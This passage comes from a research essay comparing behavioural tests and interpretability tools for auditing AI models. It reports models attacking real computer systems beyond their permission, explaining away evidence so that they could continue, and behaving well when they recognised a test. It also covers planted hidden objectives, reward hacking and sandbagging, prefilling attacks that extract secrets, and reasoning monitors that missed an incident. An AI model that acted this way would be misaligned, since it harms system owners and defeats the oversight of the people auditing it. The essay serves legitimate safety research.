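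The researchers got a clearer answer from edited reruns. Just before Mythos 5 committed to its plan, they added signs that the systems were real. The share of runs in which it wrote that the target might be real rose from about 11% to 88%, but it still went ahead about 45% of the time, as it had without the new evidence. When they added a line stating that the target was live on the public internet, it stopped pursuing that route in every run, although in 22% of runs it looked for a simulated alternative.

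The model's own recent actions also seemed to make it more likely to continue. It stopped 90% of the time when the researchers inserted a reminder of the task's limits immediately before its next action, but only 40% of the time when it had taken three turns since the reminder.

Claude Opus 4.7 had a different problem. It wrote that its target was a real company but assumed that the company was part of the exercise, since it had almost the same name as the fictional target. Reruns let the researchers separate the question of reality from the question of permission:

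| Change to the transcript | Runs in which Opus 4.7 still acted against the company |
|---|---|
| None | 69% |
| A record showing that the business had existed for years | 67% |
| A notice on the company's system that access was not permitted | 23% |
| A message to the model prohibiting access | 0% |

Evidence that the model lacked permission made a difference, but more evidence that the company was real made almost none. Most of the remaining 23% involved only looking at pages or data.

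Anthropic could therefore identify the changes that would have stopped each model, which METR could not do for the OpenAI agents. It attributed the incidents to recklessness and to biased reasoning, in which the models interpreted evidence in ways that justified carrying on. It could not establish whether Mythos 5 knew it was attacking real systems. It found no single cause in the model's training, although more alignment training reduced biased reasoning on a separate test. One weakness of the reruns is that each started partway through a transcript, so the model may just have continued the misconduct already there.

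Anthropic's researchers had access to the activations, but they put most trust in the model's written reasoning and its answers to their questions, because they had the most experience interpreting these. However, when Anthropic tested new automatic monitors that read written reasoning, they missed the Mythos 5 incident because the model's account led them to treat the environment as simulated. A classifier designed to detect cyberattacks would have blocked the incident.

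### From a question to a changed test

The Sonnet 4.5 audit combined behavioural tests with analysis of the model's activations. In the tests, the model had stopped misbehaving and started to mention tests. Its features for fake content had also grown more active, which suggested a possible cause for the change in behaviour. The researchers then changed the activity of those features and repeated the behavioural test. Without this last step, they would have known only that recognition and good behaviour had increased together.

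The Mythos 5 investigation used the same combination, but the internal evidence contributed less. It hinted that the model had unstated doubts, but making doubts explicit in the reruns hardly changed what the model did. For Opus 4.7, researchers did not need the internal step. The model's written reasoning suggested that it assumed it had permission, and they could test this by editing the text.

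Internal methods are more useful when researchers cannot change the suspected cause of a behaviour by editing the prompt. For example, an evaluator cannot easily make an invented scenario seem real, because telling the model that it is not in a test may itself look like part of a test. Steering avoids this problem because it changes the model's internal activations and leaves the prompt unchanged.

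A changed test can still be recognisable as a test. In Anthropic's simulated version of the Mythos 5 incident, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time. Two newer models, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1, did so about 30% of the time, but only after correctly stating that their surroundings were simulated. This result does not show what they would do to a system they believed was real. One way to find out would be to repeat the test while steering them away from the belief that they are in a simulation, as in the Sonnet 4.5 audit.

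## Direct comparisons of behavioural and internal evidence

Several research groups have tested behavioural and internal methods on the same task and counted how often each succeeds. These experiments are a better guide to what internal evidence adds than a single success such as the Sonnet 4.5 audit, because they also record failures. But the results depend heavily on how the researchers designed the comparison.

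### What a fair comparison needs

Researchers need to know the right answer before they can score attempts to find it, so they usually train a property, such as a secret or a bias, into a model themselves. They call the altered model a model organism, a term borrowed from biology.

To compare methods fairly, investigators also need equal resources. If one team gets the model's weights and an extra week, its success may be due to the extra time. Teams differ in skill too, so most recent experiments use the same AI agent as the investigator and change only its tools.

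The behavioural method has to be a strong one. Suppose an agent that reads a model's activations discovers its secret in 80% of trials, while an agent that simply asks succeeds in 30%. The activations seem to have added 50 points. But if a cleverer prompt also succeeds in 80% of trials, nobody needed the activations. *Pando* calls this problem the elicitation confounder, and proves a limit on what an internal tool can add. Suppose an investigator predicts a model's yes-or-no answers from a transcript and any explanation the model has given. If *I* is the extra information that a tool's output carries about the answer (the conditional mutual information, measured with natural logarithms), the tool can raise the best achievable accuracy by at most

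√(*I* / 2)

With *I* = 0.02, the limit is 10 percentage points. With *I* = 0, the tool cannot help an ideal investigator, but it might still help a weaker one by pointing out something they had missed in the transcript.

Finally, researchers have to score circuit analysis separately from other uses of white-box access, such as steering and fine-tuning. Of the comparisons described here, only *Pando* reports separate results for circuit analysis.

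### Four teams and a hidden objective

In 2025 Marks and colleagues ran an auditing game (*Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*). They trained a model to pursue reward hacking as a hidden objective, then trained it further to conceal this. Four teams with different access to the model investigated it without knowing the objective. Three of them found the objective, according to *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026).

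The study also introduced a black-box technique called user persona sampling, in which an investigator gets the model to write the user's next message instead of its own reply. The idea is that training a model to keep a secret mainly affects what it writes as the assistant. *Would this change your answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) explains that investigators can also use internal evidence, by looking for concepts that are active inside a model but appear nowhere in the conversation, and that similar strategies work to expose the model that Marks and colleagues built.

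The game showed that auditors can find a planted objective, but four teams are too few to separate the effect of access from differences in skill. Researchers also cannot repeat the game with people who already know the answer, whereas they can run an AI agent from scratch as many times as they like.

### Knowledge that a model withholds

In *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models*, Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025) trained three kinds of model to use a piece of knowledge while denying that they had it. The first gave hints about a secret word, such as "gold", without saying it. The second followed instructions written in a simple code in its prompt. The third gave advice that assumed the user was a woman (or, in another version, a man), but denied knowing the user's gender. A smaller language model, told only what kind of secret it was, then tried to guess it.

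Two black-box methods, user persona sampling and prefilling, worked best. In prefilling, the investigator writes the first words of the model's reply, such as "My secret is:", and lets the model continue. When the researchers asked for the secret directly, both methods led to the right answer more than 90% of the time for the coded instructions and the user's gender.

Internal tools, including the logit lens and a sparse autoencoder, also helped in those two cases, but less. The logit lens calculates which tokens the activations at a middle layer would predict if the model stopped there. Cywiński and colleagues think these tools did worse because a model can refuse a direct question without using its secret, so its activations contain little trace of it. The model did need its secret to answer ordinary requests, and on those the internal tools significantly improved the guesses in most settings.

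The researchers also applied the internal tools to the original models, which had no secrets. The tools gave no benefit there, except a slight one with the coded instructions, which the original model could already partly decode. The improvement therefore came from the planted knowledge. This check is similar to comparing a trained network with a randomised one.

No method worked well on the secret word when the researchers asked for it directly, because training had strongly suppressed that one English word. Prefilling worked better when they asked for the word in another language.

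### AuditBench: 56 models and one investigator

Sheshadri and colleagues made the comparison on a larger scale, with 56 altered versions of Llama 3.3 70B. They trained each of 14 behaviours, including flattery, invented citations and a secret preference for Russia's interests, into four models. Two of the four learned the behaviour from example conversations and two from invented documents that described it. Within each pair, one model received weaker training against confessing and the other received stronger training.

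The investigator was an agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5. It could always chat with the altered model, and usually had one extra tool. After writing 25,000 tokens, it made ten guesses about the hidden behaviour, and the run counted as a success if any guess was right. The researchers ran the agent 16 times for each combination of model and tools.

| What the agent had besides chat | Type | Success rate |
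|---|---|---|
| Text completion, with a helper model | Black-box | 58.0% |
| User persona sampling, with a helper model | Black-box | 53.2% |
| Prefilling, with a helper model | Black-box | 51.6% |
| Nothing | Black-box | 35.5% |
| Transcripts from Petri, an automated auditing program | Black-box | 30.9% |
| Steering towards honesty | White-box | 22.3% |

In text completion, the model continues raw text outside the usual chat format. The helper model wrote 20 or 100 varied inputs for a technique and passed the results to the agent. Without the helper, the same three techniques did no better than chat, partly because the agent used them poorly. In two-thirds of the runs that offered plain text completion, the agent never tried it.

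The best tools were therefore black-box, as in the study by Cywiński and colleagues. The value of white-box tools depended on how the researchers had trained the model. For models that had learned from documents and received the weaker training against confessing, five white-box tools raised the success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on average. They made little difference on models that had learned from conversations, and on models with the stronger training they lowered the success rate by three to four points. The hardest models had learned from conversations and received the stronger training, and on these no tool of either type beat chat by more than 2.1 points.

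One of the easier models was sceptical of AI regulation, but only when it discussed specific laws. The agent found this in one of 16 runs with chat alone and in eight with a sparse autoencoder, whose features pointed it towards AI policy. The agent succeeded in 14 runs with an activation oracle, a model trained to answer questions about another model's activations, and in 15 with prefilling and a helper. Internal evidence clearly helped, but the black-box evidence from prefilling and the helper would have been enough.

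Sheshadri and colleagues also found that a tool could produce relevant evidence without helping the agent, which they call the tool-to-agent gap. One model wrote code that contained the expected test answers instead of solving the problem. The sparse autoencoder found features for the input and output formats of programming contests, but the agent asked general questions about coding and missed the cheating. Steering towards honesty was misleading because it often made models admit to faults they did not have.

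Some of the black-box tools' lead may come from differences in how the agent could use each tool. The helper could follow a hint from the agent and try up to 100 new inputs, and the text it wrote did not count towards the agent's 25,000-token limit. The sparse autoencoder, activation oracle and logit lens returned results only for a fixed set of 50 prompts, so the agent could not use them to examine a conversation it found suspicious.

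### Pando: ten examples and a hidden rule

*Pando* controls the behavioural evidence more tightly. Each of its models makes yes-or-no decisions from ten named fields. In one scenario, the model decides whether to buy a car, and the fields include its brand, colour, age and price. A hidden decision tree uses one to four of the fields. A simple tree might first check whether the car is new, then compare its price with one limit for new cars and another for used cars.

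The researchers fine-tuned the small model Gemma 2 2B on 100,000 examples of each rule and kept only models that were more than 95% accurate. They trained a third of the models to explain their decisions truthfully, a third to give false explanations based on fields that the rule did not use, and the rest only to make the decisions.

For each model, GPT-5.1 received ten randomly chosen inputs with the model's decisions, plus the output of at most one tool, and wrote a guess at the model's rule. GPT-4.1 then applied this rule to 90 other inputs. The table gives the percentage of the model's decisions that GPT-4.1 predicted correctly, with a margin of error of about two points.

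| Evidence besides the ten examples | Models with no explanation | Models with true explanations | Models with false explanations |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 75.0 | 73.0 | 75.0 |
| The model's own explanation | 76.4 | 81.8 | 73.1 |
| Gradients | 77.9 | 75.8 | 77.6 |
| Relevance patching | 79.7 | 79.4 | 78.7 |
| Logit lens | 74.6 | 72.8 | 75.5 |
| Sparse autoencoder | 74.9 | 72.0 | 74.9 |
| Circuit tracing | 73.3 | 70.7 | 75.5 |
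| None, but a program searches for matching trees | 77.1 | 76.3 | 78.5 |

A model's explanation of its decision was the most useful evidence when it was truthful. When the explanation was false or missing, relevance patching was the most useful. This refined gradient method estimates how much each field contributed to the decision, and it beat the transcript alone by about four or five points. The logit lens, the sparse autoencoder and circuit tracing gave no reliable benefit.

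The last row shows how much the comparison depends on the behavioural baseline. The program in that row had no access to the models' internals. It searched for decision trees that fitted the ten examples and took a majority vote among them. For models with false explanations, it was almost as accurate as relevance patching. The search relied on the fact that the rule was a decision tree, which an auditor of an ordinary model would not know, but the program's score suggests that GPT-5.1 could have inferred more from the examples.

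Relevance patching was more helpful for identifying the fields in the rule. On a score that penalises both missed and wrongly included fields, it reached 78.4% for models with no explanation, compared with 61.6% for the transcript alone. With four-field rules, it led by about 23 points on this score but by less than four on predicted decisions. To predict a decision, an investigator who knows that price matters also needs to know the price at which the decision changes.

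Internal evidence also helped more when there was less behavioural evidence. With three examples instead of ten, relevance patching scored about ten points higher than the transcript alone in the two groups without truthful explanations, and this gap shrank as the number of examples grew.

*Pando* offers a reason why gradients helped and most other tools did not. A model that reads "black BMW" will represent the colour in its activations whether or not its rule uses colour. Gradients estimate how the decision would change if a field changed, which is much closer to what an investigator wants to know. In the car scenario, which field was being scored explained 47% of the variation in the logit lens's scores, and whether the rule used that field explained only another 2%. For relevance patching, which field was being scored explained 3%, and whether the rule used it explained another 56%.

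Circuit tracing is also meant to find causes, so its poor result needs a different explanation. The researchers used ready-made transcoders for Gemma 2, which may have lacked features for a rule added later by fine-tuning. They also gave the output directly to GPT-5.1, which could not test the proposed circuit by intervening on it, the step that Lindsey and colleagues relied on most. The result is therefore evidence against this kind of automated circuit tracing, but much weaker evidence against a full circuit analysis.

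The behavioural method was also limited because the investigator could not choose its ten inputs. An investigator who could choose them could start with one car and change one field at a time. Eleven questions would cover the original and one change to each field, and would often reveal which fields mattered to that decision. *Pando* describes this kind of questioning as a natural next step.

### Behaviour that nobody planted

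Karvonen and colleagues studied surprising behaviour in unaltered models. In one case, Gemma 3 27B gave the wrong range for a random number function in 26 of 30 replies explaining a piece of code. When an investigating agent renamed the function's parameters from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b", the mistake appeared in only one of 30 replies, which showed that the original names had caused the mistake.

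Experiments like this one supplied the known answers. Another agent read a transcript and a proposed change to the prompt, and estimated how likely the change was to affect the behaviour. It could also consult an activation oracle, a sparse autoencoder or a natural language autoencoder. None of these tools improved its predictions for either of the two models tested, and this held for agents from three developers.

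The same kinds of tool had helped investigators find planted behaviour. Karvonen and colleagues think a planted secret stands out because it is active when nothing in the conversation mentions it. The cause of natural behaviour is usually something in the prompt, so its presence in the activations isn't suspicious. The tools' outputs almost always described both the feature that the change targeted and the behaviour, but hardly ever connected them. The natural language autoencoder's output described one as causing the other for only 0.6% of the changes that mattered. This agrees with *Pando*, in which most tools revealed what a model represented but not what affected its decision.

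Karvonen and colleagues did not allow steering or patching, because these would come close to running the experiment whose result the agent had to predict. They suggest that causal claims may require access to the weights or circuits, which none of their tools used. They also chose behaviours whose causes an investigator could find by changing the prompt. A full investigation costs only one or two dollars. Where changing the prompt can't reveal the cause, it is harder to check whether an internal tool is right.

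### How the altered models were made

The way researchers plant a property can also change which tools appear to work. In an earlier version of their study, Cywiński and colleagues trained the secret-word and user-gender models on little besides their secrets. For the secret word, this left such clear traces in the activations that internal tools seemed unrealistically effective. They then added ten times as much unrelated conversation to the training data.

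Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026), in *How to train your model organism*, describe how damage to a model can have the opposite effect. The original *Pando* models had become worse at general conversation, and their written reasoning was easy to distinguish from an unaltered model's. Wang and colleagues retrained 80 of them on the same rules using direct preference optimisation, which teaches a model to favour one of two answers. This restored much of what the models had lost. The logit lens tended to improve most on the models whose general abilities had recovered most, so its poor score in *Pando* may be partly due to the damage.

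Wang and colleagues then planted biases, such as a tendency to choose lower doses for Asian patients, in 163 medical models. Three white-box tools all helped an auditing agent find the racial bias, but steering made it worse at finding a bias about age. With black-box access alone, the agent did better on models that mentioned the bias more often in their written reasoning (correlation 0.79).

The remedy that Cywiński and colleagues used, adding general conversation to the training data, may have a drawback. It made the medical models' written reasoning less natural in every comparison, and their activations had shown almost no artificial traces even without it. Researchers therefore can't assume that one training method will produce realistic models in every case, and a tool that works on only one kind of altered model may not work on an ordinary model.

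### Unfamiliar data

A method can also do well on familiar data but fail when the data change. *Stop Demanding Mechanistic Understanding of AI That We Have Never Achieved* proposes the Predictive Understanding Benchmark to detect this. The benchmark would score any method, behavioural or internal, by how well it predicts a model's behaviour in four increasingly difficult settings, the hardest of which would test whether the method still works on a different model.

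A pilot study used Gemma 2 2B and two sets of factual questions. It measured predictions with the Brier score, the average squared difference between the predicted probabilities and what happened. Lower scores are better. On unfamiliar data, a probe on the model's activations scored 0.501, which the paper describes as chance. This is consistent with the version of the score that adds the errors for both possible outcomes, in which always predicting 50% gives 0.5² + 0.5² = 0.5. A method based on behavioural features scored 0.104 on the same data. The ranking of methods changed between settings, so a test on familiar data alone could have favoured the wrong method.

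This small result comes from one probe on one model. The probe may have learned something specific to its training questions, and the pilot did not test a circuit. The paper uses the result to support a broader argument that demanding a mechanistic account of AI is a double standard, because people trust humans in high-stakes jobs based on their behaviour, without scanning their brains. Better prediction does favour behavioural methods, but a good record on past questions is weaker evidence about a model that may behave differently when it detects a test.

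### Objectives are easier to plant than capabilities

Most of these comparisons concern objectives, biases or decision rules, which are closer to propensities than to capabilities. The withheld knowledge and the UK sandbagging game are exceptions. When a model states its secret after prefilling, this demonstrates a capability directly, whereas a logit lens reading shows only that the information is present. In the sandbagging game, the most effective method was fine-tuning, which is also behavioural.

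Activation-reading tools may be less useful for finding hidden capabilities than these experiments suggest. An objective or bias affects many of a model's ordinary replies, so it has many chances to appear in the activations. A capability that the model is not using may not appear there, just as the secret often didn't when a model refused a direct question. An investigator would first have to elicit the capability by finding a task that made the model use it.

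Researchers can avoid some of the problems of planted secrets by studying models that already withhold information. *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation* (2026) studies censored Chinese models, using methods such as prefilling, steering and fine-tuning for honesty.

The models in the later experiments are also small or old by the standards of late 2026. *Pando* and the pilot used a model with about two billion parameters, and Llama 3.3 70B, the largest model in any of the tool comparisons, dates from 2024. Prefilling may work less well on more capable models, which would make internal evidence more valuable. If their secrets arise over long training, they may also be more spread out in the activations, which would make that evidence harder to find.

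Researchers could compare how well the two methods reveal capabilities by using the earlier example of multiplication. They could train some models to look up products in a table and others to calculate them. One team would ask the models to multiply short numbers, and another would trace circuits on the same questions. Both teams would predict how well each model would multiply longer numbers, and the researchers could then test the models on those numbers.

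## Why different teams do each kind of work

Different teams usually do behavioural testing and circuit analysis, even within one company. Teams publish their aims but rarely explain why they work separately, so most explanations for the split are inferences from what each kind of work requires.

### Who does what

Three of the best-known outside evaluators work mainly with behavioural tests. METR measures what AI agents can do and reviews companies' own risk assessments. Apollo Research looks for deception and hidden aims, and the UK AI Security Institute tests for dangerous capabilities for the government. All three also have some experience with methods that examine a model's internals. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) sets out a research agenda for the field. Its authors include six people who worked at Apollo and one who worked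 at METR. The UK institute's sandbagging game involved probes and sparse autoencoders.

Anthropic's *Research* page lists Interpretability, Alignment and the Frontier Red Team as separate teams. Anthropic says the Interpretability team aims to explain models' behaviour and find problems that are hard to see from outside, such as a model whose stated reasoning differs from what it is doing. According to Anthropic's *Alignment* page, the Alignment team trains Claude to be helpful, honest and harmless, and tests whether it stays honest and harmless in a wide range of situations. The Frontier Red Team tests the full extent of models' capabilities and, according to Anthropic's *Frontier Red Team* page, turns technical findings into evidence for decision-makers in national security, policy and industry.

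In practice the teams' work overlaps. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) describes how Anthropic used these autoencoders, which explain a model's internal activations, to audit Claude Opus 4.6 before release. Anthropic found cases in which the model believed it was being tested but did not say so, and checked its findings with other methods, including changes to the prompt. Shone and Dunlap's study of neurons appeared on the Alignment team's blog. They found that neurons usually detect harmful text better than a keyword search but less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples.

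Google DeepMind and OpenAI also do both kinds of work. Each has published a framework for testing its models for dangerous capabilities, and researchers at each have worked on mechanistic interpretability. Goodfire specialises in interpretability and sells tools based on it. Transluce, a non-profit research lab, is harder to classify, because its researchers traced the agreement circuit in Llama 3.1 8B and also make software for searching agents' transcripts.

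### Access to the weights

Most outside evaluators cannot analyse circuits because companies do not let them see the activations. When METR (2026) assessed Claude Mythos 5.1 before its release, Anthropic gave it ten business days of access through an API, a connection that lets a program send queries to the model. METR could read the model's written reasoning, but relied mainly on information from Anthropic, including scores on 212 benchmarks, answers to a questionnaire and an interview with a staff member. This kind of access is not enough to train a probe or trace a circuit.

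Companies have reason to guard the weights, because a thief could run the model without the company's filters and fine-tune it to remove its refusals, and a competitor would get a finished product for free. In *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), Anthropic gives similar reasons for not publishing everything relevant to safety, saying that some of the information could help malicious actors and some, such as details of computing power and training, is commercially sensitive. But the risk of theft is also a reason to give evaluators more access, since they can't find out what a thief could do with the weights unless they can do the same things.

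The investigation of the Hugging Face break-in is an extreme case, because METR could not even query the main model. Henry (2026), in *Unread, Not Unreadable*, found none of the words "activation", "interpretability" and "mechanistic" in METR's 91-page report. OpenAI's own 51-page report did not contain them either. Henry accepts that access was not the only obstacle, since Google DeepMind's researchers had written that most existing techniques struggle with large models that act over many steps in complex environments. A simpler method might also have been enough. OpenAI wrote that its current monitoring of written reasoning would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in if it had been running.

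Secrecy cannot fully explain the division. Anthropic has separate teams for behavioural testing and circuit analysis, and most evaluations of open-weight models are behavioural even though anyone can download these models and examine their activations.

### Cost, speed and skills

Evaluators can reuse behavioural tasks on each new model. Circuit researchers usually have to train a new transcoder for each model, then find and validate a circuit for each behaviour. This process is probably too slow for an evaluator with ten business days.

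Internal methods can be cheaper than behavioural ones for a company monitoring a model in use. In Goodfire's *Models know when they're reward hacking* (2026), researchers trained probes to detect reward hacking by agents. They note that one investigation at Anthropic involved 481 million transcripts. If each transcript were 2,000 tokens long, having a second language model read them all once would cost about $962,000 at one dollar per million tokens. A probe that runs alongside the model uses activations the model already computes, and adds little more than one multiplication for each number in them.

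Goodfire, which has a commercial interest in the result, reports that its probes caught cases of reward hacking that language models missed when they read the written reasoning. It found reward hacking in 50–96% of runs across three open-weight models and three benchmarks, but its definition is broad and includes reasoning about hidden tests and copying a remembered solution.

The two kinds of work also require different skills. An evaluator designing a hacking test has to know how real attacks work and how long a professional would need. A circuit researcher needs linear algebra and good judgement about what a feature represents. *Who Should Develop Which AI Evaluations?* (Thurnherr, Trager and colleagues, 2025) lists skills and information among the considerations for deciding whether governments, companies or third parties should develop a test. Another consideration is the conflict of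 interest when a company assesses its own models.

Skill is one of the few reasons a team states openly. Google DeepMind's interpretability researchers choose problems by comparative advantage, looking for work where their experience is most useful. AI agents that can use both kinds of tool, such as the investigator in AuditBench, may eventually make specialist skills less important.

### What safety policies and laws ask for

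Company safety policies often set goals that only a behavioural test can check. In February 2026, Anthropic set a goal of finding jailbreaks in its filters for chemical and biological weapons at least as well as all the participants combined in its bug bounty, which pays outsiders to report weaknesses. According to Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates*, the company built an automated system, compared it with bounties it had run on its biological weapons filters between April and September, and met the goal in October. The company could make that comparison without knowing how the filters worked inside.

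The EU's AI Act likewise requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to evaluate them and to document adversarial testing, such as red-teaming. A team that has to report whether a model has crossed a threshold will tend to choose a method that produces a score. Hubinger's proposal to judge developers by how well they understand their models would give companies more reason to pay for circuit analysis, but regulators would first need a way to measure understanding.

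### Commercial interest

Interpretability could also be profitable. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has argued that people do not use AI in many high-stakes financial and safety-critical settings because developers cannot fully set limits on what it does. He suggests that if developers could look inside models, they might systematically block all jailbreaks and find out what dangerous knowledge a model has.

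OpenAI has held talks with Goodfire about an acquisition or partnership, according to The Information's *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman’s Eye*. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, was particularly interested in Cammarata's work on neurons. Some people in AI safety object that Goodfire uses interpretability to make models more capable. Others reply that the same understanding could make models safer.

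Companies have mixed incentives about behavioural tests. They want high benchmark scores to show customers, but a test for dangerous capabilities can only delay a product or make it look bad. This is probably one reason non-profits and governments do so much of that testing.

### Evidence that outsiders will accept

Evaluators often have to convince people who know little about how models work. In *To be legible, evidence of misalignment probably has to be behavioral* (Redwood Research, 2025), Ryan Greenblatt argues that evidence from a model's internals alone will rarely convince such people that the model is misaligned, meaning that it pursues aims its developers did not intend.

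Withdrawing a misaligned model would be expensive, so the people who decide will want evidence they can understand. Greenblatt imagines a tool that reads a model's internals and accurately reports its predictions. The tool reports that a proposed action would have terrible consequences, which are unlikely to be an accident. But nobody can see how the action would cause them, even after an explanation. Greenblatt thinks this report would not persuade the people in charge, even if theory and experiments strongly supported the tool. Greenblatt thinks a deception probe that responded more strongly whenever the model was offered a fake chance to escape would not persuade them either.

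Greenblatt concludes that convincing evidence has to rest at least partly on behaviour that many people can understand, though even that may not be enough. Internal methods could help investigators find such behaviour, for example by identifying an input that makes the model do something plainly terrible. Investigators would have to limit this search, because with enough effort they might make any model look misaligned. Internal evidence could also help explain behaviour people have already seen, for example by showing whether a model sabotaged research because it was misaligned.

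One reader of the essay responded that interpretability researchers should learn to explain their results better. A stronger objection is that people accept evidence they cannot follow if the method has a good record, as most jurors do with DNA evidence. People could come to trust a tool that examines a model's internals in the same way, but only if investigators could check its answers in many cases. So far, they can do this for hidden aims mainly in auditing games.

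The argument is also about what will persuade people, which may differ from what is true. If a model behaves well whenever it recognises a test, evaluators may find no evidence of misbehaviour before it does real harm. Greenblatt accepts that internal evidence would still be useful in that case. Staff who trusted it could take more precautions, and a company could commit in advance to act on it. Researchers could also use a detector for misalignment to develop ways of removing it, although training a model against the detector may only teach the model to avoid detection.

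The case for behavioural evidence is simpler for capabilities, because an official who watches a model perform a task can see that the model is capable of it. Teams that report to governments therefore have good reason to specialise in behavioural testing, and the Frontier Red Team's stated aim of informing decision-makers is consistent with this.

### Whether evaluations change decisions

Even convincing evidence may not change what a company does. Some people who campaign to prevent human extinction from AI think evaluation organisations do more harm than good. They argue that evaluations matter only if somebody has to act on the results. Evaluators' plans assume that laws will require independent audits and stop companies from releasing models with dangerous capabilities. The critics say no such laws exist and, as far as they know, no outside evaluation has forced a company to block or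 delay a model. They would rather put the money and talent into getting such laws passed.

The critics also object that a company can continue its work until an evaluator shows that a particular model is dangerous. They think the company should have to prove first that its work is safe. They also doubt that evaluators are independent, because evaluators rely on companies for access and often belong to the same social circle as company staff.

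Defenders of evaluations say that evaluators helped get laws such as the EU's AI Act, California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act passed. They add that legislators can more easily require a test that already exists. One defender compares the burden of proof for AI with that for medicines. The United States did not require drug companies to prove that new drugs were both safe and effective until 1962, after earlier laws had prepared the way and a disaster had caused a public outcry. Defenders also argue that some staff will inevitably move between companies and evaluators because few people have the expertise.

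METR's record is evidence against the charge that evaluators merely provide good publicity. Anthropic argued in February 2026 that its models posed a very low risk of catastrophe through automated research. METR wrote in its *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* that the company's report did not adequately support this conclusion. But METR had no power to make Anthropic act on the review, so the critics' main point still holds. It applies equally to evidence from circuit analysis, since a company can ignore those findings as easily as it can ignore test scores.

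### Google DeepMind's pragmatic turn

Interpretability researchers have also disagreed about how to measure their progress. In December 2025, Neel Nanda, Josh Engels and colleagues announced in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that Google DeepMind's interpretability team had moved away from trying to reverse-engineer whole networks. The team would instead work directly on problems that matter for the safety of very advanced AI, and judge its methods by whether they helped with those problems.

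The team's experience with sparse autoencoders contributed to this change. In 2024 the team had judged them largely by how accurately they rebuilt a model's activations from a few features. The researchers could improve this score, but they did not know how much error was acceptable or what a better score meant for practical use. They learned more when they tried the autoencoders on specific tasks. For example, they had expected a probe that used a few interpretable features to cope better with unfamiliar data than an ordinary probe, but it mostly did not.

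The team now recommends trying simple methods first and choosing a "proxy task", which has an objective score and is close enough to the real goal that success would count as progress. One of its main examples is the audit of Claude Sonnet 4.5, where simple steering worked better than more complex methods (Nanda, 2025, *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*). The team accepts that this approach is broader than classic mechanistic interpretability. It does not want everyone to stop more ambitious work, and cannot rule out that it would succeed with more time.

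Some researchers object that the approach abandons basic science. They argue that important discoveries often come from curiosity, and that Newton and Darwin could not have predicted how their theories would change the world. A rule that favoured projects with a clear benefit within ten years might have excluded their work. Others reply that most progress comes from small improvements, and that these could greatly reduce the risks from AI even if nobody fully understands a model.

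Critics also object that internal methods require more resources than black-box methods but now have to beat them on the same scores. A project that reveals how a model works without improving a score may then lose support. They fear that the methods that keep support will be ones like the natural language autoencoder, which is useful in audits but doesn't let researchers tell which part of an activation produced a given phrase.

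AuditBench and *Pando* suggest that this concern is realistic, because most of the internal tools did no better than black-box methods. Researchers still need an external check on their explanations, because several methods have produced plausible accounts of networks with random weights. A proxy task can provide one, as long as researchers do not treat a higher score as proof that they understand the mechanism.

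### Anthropic's new priorities

Anthropic's interpretability team announced a similar change a year later, on 3 December 2026. It had mainly tried to understand models fully by breaking them down into interpretable components. Lindsey (2026) writes in *Interpretability team priorities update* that the team now focuses more on research likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. It still does basic research on how models think and generalise.

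One of Lindsey's reasons is that models' written reasoning may become less informative. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and OpenAI has reported that GPT-6 Astra's reasoning is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. Monitors that read activations would become more important if these trends continued.

Lindsey also cites the growing need to explain misbehaviour, such as the recent attacks on real computer systems. Investigators often need to know what the model was "thinking" or what in its context led it to act. The team also hopes to predict how training will affect a model's alignment.

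The two announcements rest on different arguments. Google DeepMind's team thought near-complete understanding was still far out of reach, while Lindsey emphasises that safety work needs internal methods now. In both cases, interpretability researchers are taking on problems that evaluators also study, such as evaluation awareness and the causes of bad behaviour. This should make the teams less divided, but it may leave fewer people working on detailed circuit analysis.

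### New terms for outside evaluators

Some outside evaluators are also gaining closer access to the models. In *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (September 2026), Anthropic announced that evaluators from the consulting firm Accenture would work inside Anthropic. Embedded evaluators can watch a model develop during training, follow the decisions about it and speak to staff. On 15 October, Anthropic announced that it had started to give a team from METR similar access, and that METR would publish its results. In *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic*, Boero (2026) reports that the METR team has six members and that Anthropic cannot veto its conclusions.

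Before the October announcement, Anthropic had much more control over what METR published. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) appeared five days after the announcement but followed the older terms, because the review had been agreed beforehand. By November, METR had broader access and could tell readers when Anthropic had removed something.

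| Published in 2026 | Subject | What METR could use | Anthropic's control over the text |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 September | Claude Mythos 5.1 before release | Ten business days of API access, benchmark scores, a questionnaire and an interview | Could review and edit it, and METR approved the final version |
| 20 October | Misalignment section of the August risk report | The internal version of the report | Could veto or redact it, but redacted nothing |
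| 5 November | How far AI was speeding up Anthropic's research | Extensive non-public data | Could redact non-public information, and METR could disclose this |

The new terms still leave readers dependent on METR's judgement. *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (METR, 2026) gives METR's main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, saying it could help other developers move faster. METR lists the important evidence it could and could not discuss, so readers at least know what is missing. But much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and outsiders cannot judge whether METR chose the right one.

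METR still disagreed with Anthropic in public. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the models Anthropic had on 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought they might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold.

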